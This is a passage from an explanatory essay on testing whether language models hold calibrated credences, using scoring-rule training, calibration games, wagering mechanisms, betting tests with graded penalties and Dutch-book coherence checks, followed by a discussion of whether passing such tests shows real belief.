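It is less clear that the reward gave the model a better sense of its own accuracy. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained only on right answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the scoring rule. So on familiar questions, the reward may mainly have taught the model to report information it already had. On the other sets, stated confidence after scoring-rule training did better than the other model's token probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), which suggests that the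 reward taught the model something more.

Even after the training, the model's confidence in competing answers to an unfamiliar question, only one of which could be right, often added up to more than 1. By de Finetti's argument, someone who sold the model a contract on each answer at those prices could be sure of a profit.

### Points that exist only in the prompt

In *Credence Calibration Game?*, Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) tried to improve models' calibration without changing their weights. They adapted a game designed for people, in which a player answers two-choice questions, states a confidence from 50% to 99%, and wins or loses points accordingly. Four open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, played 50 questions. After each question, the researchers told the model its score and whether it was "currently overconfident" or underconfident. They then gave it harder questions from two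 standard tests, with a summary of its record in the prompt.

Calibration error fell in every case, by 0.05 to 0.13, but often remained very high. For the smallest model on one test, it fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 3.8 percentage points.

The points themselves probably contributed little to the improvement. Fang and colleagues used two scoring schemes. In one, a right answer at 60% confidence won 26 points and a wrong one lost 26, while at 99% confidence the model won or lost 99. A player who is 60% sure expects 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 points from an honest report and 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 from claiming 99%. This scheme rewards anyone more than 50% sure for exaggerating, although the instructions said that honesty was the key to playing well. In the other scheme, a wrong answer at 99% lost 564 points, and exaggerating no longer raised the expected score.

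The models' calibration error fell by an average of 0.07 under the first scheme and 0.09 under the second, although the first scheme should have made them more overconfident if they had been playing for points. They seem to have responded mainly to being told they were overconfident. The heavier penalty may have helped as a further hint, but it's impossible to say how much without a version that gave the same feedback and no points.

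### Wagers learned from payouts

WALLA, a system for combining several models' forecasts, uses wagers whose results do change some weights. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each model give a forecast and a wager, and forecasts with larger wagers count for more. (David Pennock also worked on the 2004 comparison of play money and real money.) If a model wagers w, its payout is

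w × (own score − score of the others − kw),

where the scores come from a proper scoring rule and k sets a charge that grows with the wager. If the model expects to beat the others by A, its expected payout is wA − kw². This is highest when w = A/(2k), so the best wager is proportional to A. A model that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing.

A WALLA wager is therefore a measure of a model's expected advantage over the others, not of its credence. Suppose k is 1/2 and the score is minus the squared error. If every model puts an event at 95%, none has an advantage, and each should wager zero despite being nearly certain. If one model has private information that lowers its credence to 55% while the others stay at 95%, its expected advantage is (0.95 − 0.55)², or 0.16, and it should wager that much. Luo and colleagues built one of their test sets around cases like this,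 in which the better-informed model is less certain.

Luo and colleagues froze the models' weights, so the models learn nothing from winning or losing and would give the same forecasts without any payouts. Instead, they trained a small separate network for each model to set the wager from the model's internal activity. After each question, they used the payout to work out what the best wager would have been, and trained the network towards it. The combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of methods that give one central system access to every model's internal activity. This suggests that a model's activity contains usable information about when it will do better than others.

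### Stakes that shape and stakes that elicit

A stake can shape a model's confidence only if winning or losing changes the model. Rewards and penalties in training do change it, but the effect depends on what they reward. Log loss rewards predicting text, a right-or-wrong grade rewards guessing well, and the scoring rule in *Beyond Binary Rewards* rewards stating accurate probabilities. None of them directly rewards sensible bets, so a model could learn to state accurate probabilities and still accept bad odds.

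Asking a model to bet coins in a prompt can at most elicit confidence that training has already produced. Reporting the results back in the prompt can also change what the model says next, as it did in the calibration game, but only while the results remain in the prompt. Neither effect requires the model to mind losing. Similarly, a person who learned caution by losing real money at cards may stay cautious when playing for matchsticks, and her bets would still be evidence of how strong her hand is.

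The matchsticks work because she has learned how stakes in card games relate to outcomes, but most models may never have learned this about penalties stated in a prompt. If a prompt says that a wrong answer loses 100 points but the training reward is the same whatever the prompt says, training encourages the model to ignore the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state the penalty in the question and then apply it. If developers trained models this way, varying the penalty from question to question, the stated penalty would match the real one during training. A model might then respond to a penalty it had never seen before, even in a conversation where nothing depended on its answer.

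## How to build a betting test for a language model

A betting test has to distinguish calibrated belief from fluent assertion, even though both can produce the same sentence. If a model's credences are calibrated, its bets should match the confidence it gives elsewhere, and claims it will back only at a low price should turn out false more often than claims it will back at a high price. Each step below rules out an explanation other than calibrated belief for how a model bets.

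### Measuring confidence before any bet

The researcher should measure the model's confidence in one conversation and offer the bet in another. If the model has just written "80%", it can choose a bet to match the number. Asking people for a belief can also change what they do next, and they can't forget the question. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with language models by using separate conversations. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that ordinary question-answering tests can't check whether belief and action agree, because the stated belief and the scored answer are the same thing.

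One measure of confidence isn't enough, because each depends partly on the researcher's choices. Keeling and Street (2024) discuss temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, it will give the likelier answer 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost always at a temperature near zero. Agreement between samples is therefore a poor measure of confidence unless the researcher leaves the trained probabilities unaltered, usually by setting the temperature to 1 and letting the model pick from every possible word.

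The token probability of "yes" can also differ between "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Some of the probability goes to other words, such as "probably", and Keeling and Street know of no principled way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". It is safer to record stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between samples, each with several wordings, and to treat the model's credence as uncertain where the results differ.

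### Offering the same claim on many terms

A fixed bet that the model can only accept or decline is less likely to be misunderstood than a question about what odds the model considers fair. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o for fair odds, and the model gave 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the question was shorter. It seems to have misunderstood what odds are.

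With 1 point for a right answer and none for abstaining, penalties of 0.25, 1, 3, 9 and 19 points for a wrong answer set the confidence thresholds for answering at 20%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%. If a model answers when the penalty is 3 and abstains when it is 9, its indifference point is between 75% and 90%. The researcher should make each offer in a new conversation, because otherwise the model may stay consistent with its last reply or take rising penalties as a hint to stop. The researcher should also repeat each offer, because replies vary, and look for the penalty at which the model answers half the time. If the test uses prices instead of penalties, the prompt should explain that a computer drew them at random, so they carry no information about the claim.

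The researcher also needs to know how the model bets when the chances are known. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that a model can't receive a payment and might not care about money if it could. Instead of assuming how the model treats points, a researcher can measure it by offering bets on coin tosses or on draws from a bag of chips whose contents the prompt describes. Pal and colleagues used a fair coin to check models' arithmetic, but uneven odds reveal more. If 70 of 100 chips are red and a contract that pays $1 on red costs 80 cents, the right bet is against red, and a model that just backs the more likely colour will get it wrong.

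Smolin and Wilder describe models' decisions with a formula that can be adapted for this purpose:

log-odds of answering = α + β × (log-odds of credence − log-odds of threshold),

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A model that follows the rule has an α of zero and a large β, so it nearly always answers when its credence is above the threshold and hardly ever when it is below. A positive α means that it bets too readily, and a β near zero means that it barely reacts to the terms. With the chips, the credence is known from the prompt, so the researcher can estimate α and β from the bets the model accepts. The same two numbers then allow the researcher to work back from a bet on a real question to the credence behind it.

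This assumes that the model treats a question like a bag of chips. People don't always do so, since Heath and Tversky's students preferred to bet on subjects they knew. Swapping the sides of the bet gives a partial check. If a model pays up to 80 cents for a contract on a claim and up to 40 cents for one on its negation, the two prices add up to $1.20. Perhaps it likes betting and overpays by 10 cents on each side, in which case its credence is

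(0.80 + (1 − 0.40))/2 = 0.70.

But this average will be wrong if the model overpays only for its own answer, or only when accepting the offer means saying "yes". Rewording the offer so that "yes" sometimes means declining can show which of these is happening.

The test should also ask each question in more than one wording. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that paraphrasing a factual question changed a Qwen model's sampled confidence by 16 percentage points on average. They drew only 16 samples per wording, so chance probably explains part of the change, but a credence estimated from one wording could still be well off.

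### Checking the bets against outcomes

To test whether the credences behind the bets are accurate, the researcher has to compare the indifference points with outcomes. The questions should be new, so that the model can't have memorised the answers, and should include hard ones that it answers as fluently as easy ones. To find these, the researcher can ask people who don't know the right answers to rate how sure each reply sounds, and then keep easy and hard questions whose replies got the same ratings. The prose of those replies carries almost no information about accuracy, so if the model's bets still separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the bets must contain information that the prose doesn't.

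Testers should also report the results by topic and difficulty. Matta and colleagues stress that a model can be calibrated on a whole test but badly miscalibrated on parts of it, for example when overconfidence about medicine cancels out underconfidence about geography.

Yamin and colleagues add a check that requires no assumption about how the model weighs wins against losses. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about a claim, whether the model bets should not help predict the outcome any further. Suppose a model rates 100 claims at 70% and bets on half of them. If 42 of those 50 come true but only 28 of the other 50 do, its decisions used information that its ratings left out. Yamin and colleagues found such differences in tests of medical diagnosis, though the differences were small for the strongest models.

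### Three models with the same prose

In an invented example, three models would give the same answers to 100 questions, in equally confident prose, and 68 of the answers are right. One model answers every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The other two abstain whenever their credence is below the threshold, but only one of them has accurate credences.

| Questions | Right answers | Overconfident model's credence | Calibrated model's credence |
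|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 38 (95%) | 99% | 95% |
| 30 medium | 21 (70%) | 92% | 70% |
| 30 hard | 9 (30%) | 60% | 30% |

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

| Model | Right and wrong at penalty 1 | Score | Right and wrong at penalty 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 68 and 32 | 36 | 68 and 32 | −220 |
| Overconfident | 68 and 32 | 36 | 59 and 11 | −40 |
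| Calibrated | 59 and 11 | 48 | 38 and 2 | 20 |

At a penalty of 1, the overconfident model answers every question, so it can't be distinguished from the model that always answers. Raising the penalty to 9 separates them, because the overconfident model then declines 30 questions. But the calibrated model also declines 30 more questions than it did at a penalty of 1, so the change in abstention can't distinguish it from the overconfident model. AUROC can't either, because it is 0.83 for both models, which rank the questions in the same order.

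A tester can tell the models apart by comparing the threshold with each model's accuracy on the questions it only just accepts. At a penalty of 9, a model must be right more than 90% of the time to gain from answering. The overconfident model answers the medium questions and gets 70% of them right. Those 30 answers earn 21 points and lose 81, and this net loss of 60 accounts for the whole difference between the scores of −40 and 20. The overconfident model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

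But its bets have another possible explanation. A model with perfectly accurate credences would bet in exactly the same way if it treated every penalty as a fifth of its stated size. It would answer only when its credence was above 17% at a penalty of 1 and above 64% at a penalty of 9, so it too would answer everything in the first case and decline only the hard questions in the second. The test therefore needs bets with known odds to distinguish the two models. If both were offered a 70% chance of drawing a winning chip, with 1 point to win and 9 to lose, the overconfident model would decline and the model that shrinks penalties would accept.

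The confidence measured beforehand also helps explain why a model always answers. If the model gave 95%, 70% and 30% to the three groups, it has good information but ignores the stakes. If it gave 99% to everything, its numbers, like its prose, don't show which answers are more likely to be right.

A real test would need more than 100 questions. With 30 medium questions, the 60-point gap between the overconfident and calibrated models would have a standard deviation of about 25 points from luck alone. With ten times as many questions, the gap would grow to 600 points and the standard deviation to about 80.

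### Looking for Dutch books

A Dutch book exposes some errors without an answer key, and the profit it guarantees measures how incoherent a model's prices are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models this way. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They then asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be made from those ranges. A computer then found the most profitable set of bets.

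In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock and 0.3833 to a small rise, but 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". At those probabilities, a trader could buy a third of a $1 contract on each separate event for 26.1 cents in total and sell a third of a contract on the combined event for 27.2 cents. The payouts would cancel whatever the stock did, and the trader would keep 1.1 cents.

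The average guaranteed profit per $1 of contracts ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to have better Brier scores, but those scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", usually made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Asking it about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence, so putting questions in one conversation can hide inconsistencies that appear when they are asked separately.

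The same caution applies to an impressive result for GPT-5. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reported that earlier models made errors of probability much like people's. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 people who had estimated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning various states in 2020. The two candidates' chances in a state should add up to 1. People's totals were off by 0.248 on average and GPT-5's by 0.00004. But GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and there were only six questions about single states, so it could always see its estimate for the rival candidate. It did less well on combinations of results, rating two together as more likely than one of them alone in 18.8% of cases. People made this error in 58.5% of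 cases.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked each question separately. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1.

| Source of the probability | Average distance from 1 | Said yes to both, of 480 pairs | Said no to both |
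|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Qwen leaned towards "yes" when it stated its confidence and strongly towards "no" when the researchers read its token probabilities. Comparing its bets with only one of these measures would have been misleading.

Coherence can also be a side effect of extreme confidence. Matta and colleagues used questions that take two steps to answer, and then supplied the answer to the first step. This can only make a question easier, so confidence should not fall. A Qwen model's sampled confidence fell in 31% of cases, though some of these drops were probably due to chance. Its stated confidence and token probabilities seldom fell, but only because they were nearly always close to 100%.

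A model can pass every coherence test and still be poorly calibrated, just as Ruth would still have lost money with coherent prices. The overconfident model in the invented example could pass by pricing each medium answer at 92 cents and its negation at 8 cents. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every "not X" a probability of 2/3. It would pass all their checks, even though its probabilities contain no information about any item.

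Failing is more informative than passing, because incoherent probabilities can't all be accurate. Jev gave "the label is X" an average probability of 38%, but exactly a third of those statements were true, so its probabilities were about 5 points too high on average. Researchers could work this out without knowing the right label for any item. Developers can also easily repeat the test whenever they retrain a model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, but that models with additional training on a narrow task often did.

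### What passing would show

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that passes all these tests, including those that involve outcomes, would have credences or would only behave as if it did.

Keeling and Street distinguish two meanings of "credence". For a behaviourist, a credence is something that can be derived from a consistent pattern of choices, as in Savage's theory of rational choice. A betting test checks for such a pattern, so on this view passing it would be enough to show that a model has credences. For a mentalist, a credence is a real mental state that helps to cause choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it in the mentalist sense, because they want to explain how a model works. They consider it plausible that models have credences in this sense, but found the evidence inconclusive in 2024. They add that even if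 models have them, the usual measurements may not detect them. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly concludes that whether consistent answers count as beliefs depends on whether one accepts a behavioural measure of belief.

Smolin and Wilder discuss a view close to the behaviourist one, that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. They don't commit to this view, but their predictions of a model's responses relied on a single inferred number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief. With the most capable models, this worked well even when the data used to fit the formula included neither the subject nor the way of describing the decision, so defenders of the view can fairly ask what else belief requires.

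The opposing view is that training could produce the right bets without any credence behind them. A model might learn to abstain on questions about minor historical figures when the penalty is above 3, on long multiplications when it is above 10, and so on for thousands of kinds of question. It would do well on any test that resembled its training, even though nothing inside it represented how likely an answer was to be right. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes their tests, some nearly rational agent who really held the stated beliefs could have made the same choices, but this doesn't show that the model is such an agent.

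Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that plays the role of belief. It should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to know, coherent, much the same across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words can't have beliefs. They point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people still form true beliefs some of the time.

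What researchers find inside a model can also mislead them. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined classifiers that seemed to detect from a model's activity whether it took a sentence to be true. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The classifiers had picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Weak results are just as hard to interpret. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) acknowledges that if changing such a signal hardly affects what a model does, the researchers may have found only part of the state that governs its actions.

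Combining the two approaches would give the strongest evidence. A researcher could look for a signal that predicts accuracy when no bet is on offer, alter it, and see whether the model's stated confidence and its bets on unfamiliar questions shift by matching amounts. A single credence would explain that result more easily than thousands of separate habits would. A strict mentalist could still object, but the objection would have little bearing on what the model does. Until someone gets such a result, the possibility of separate habits is a practical reason for caution, because such habits could fail without warning on a kind of question the test left out.
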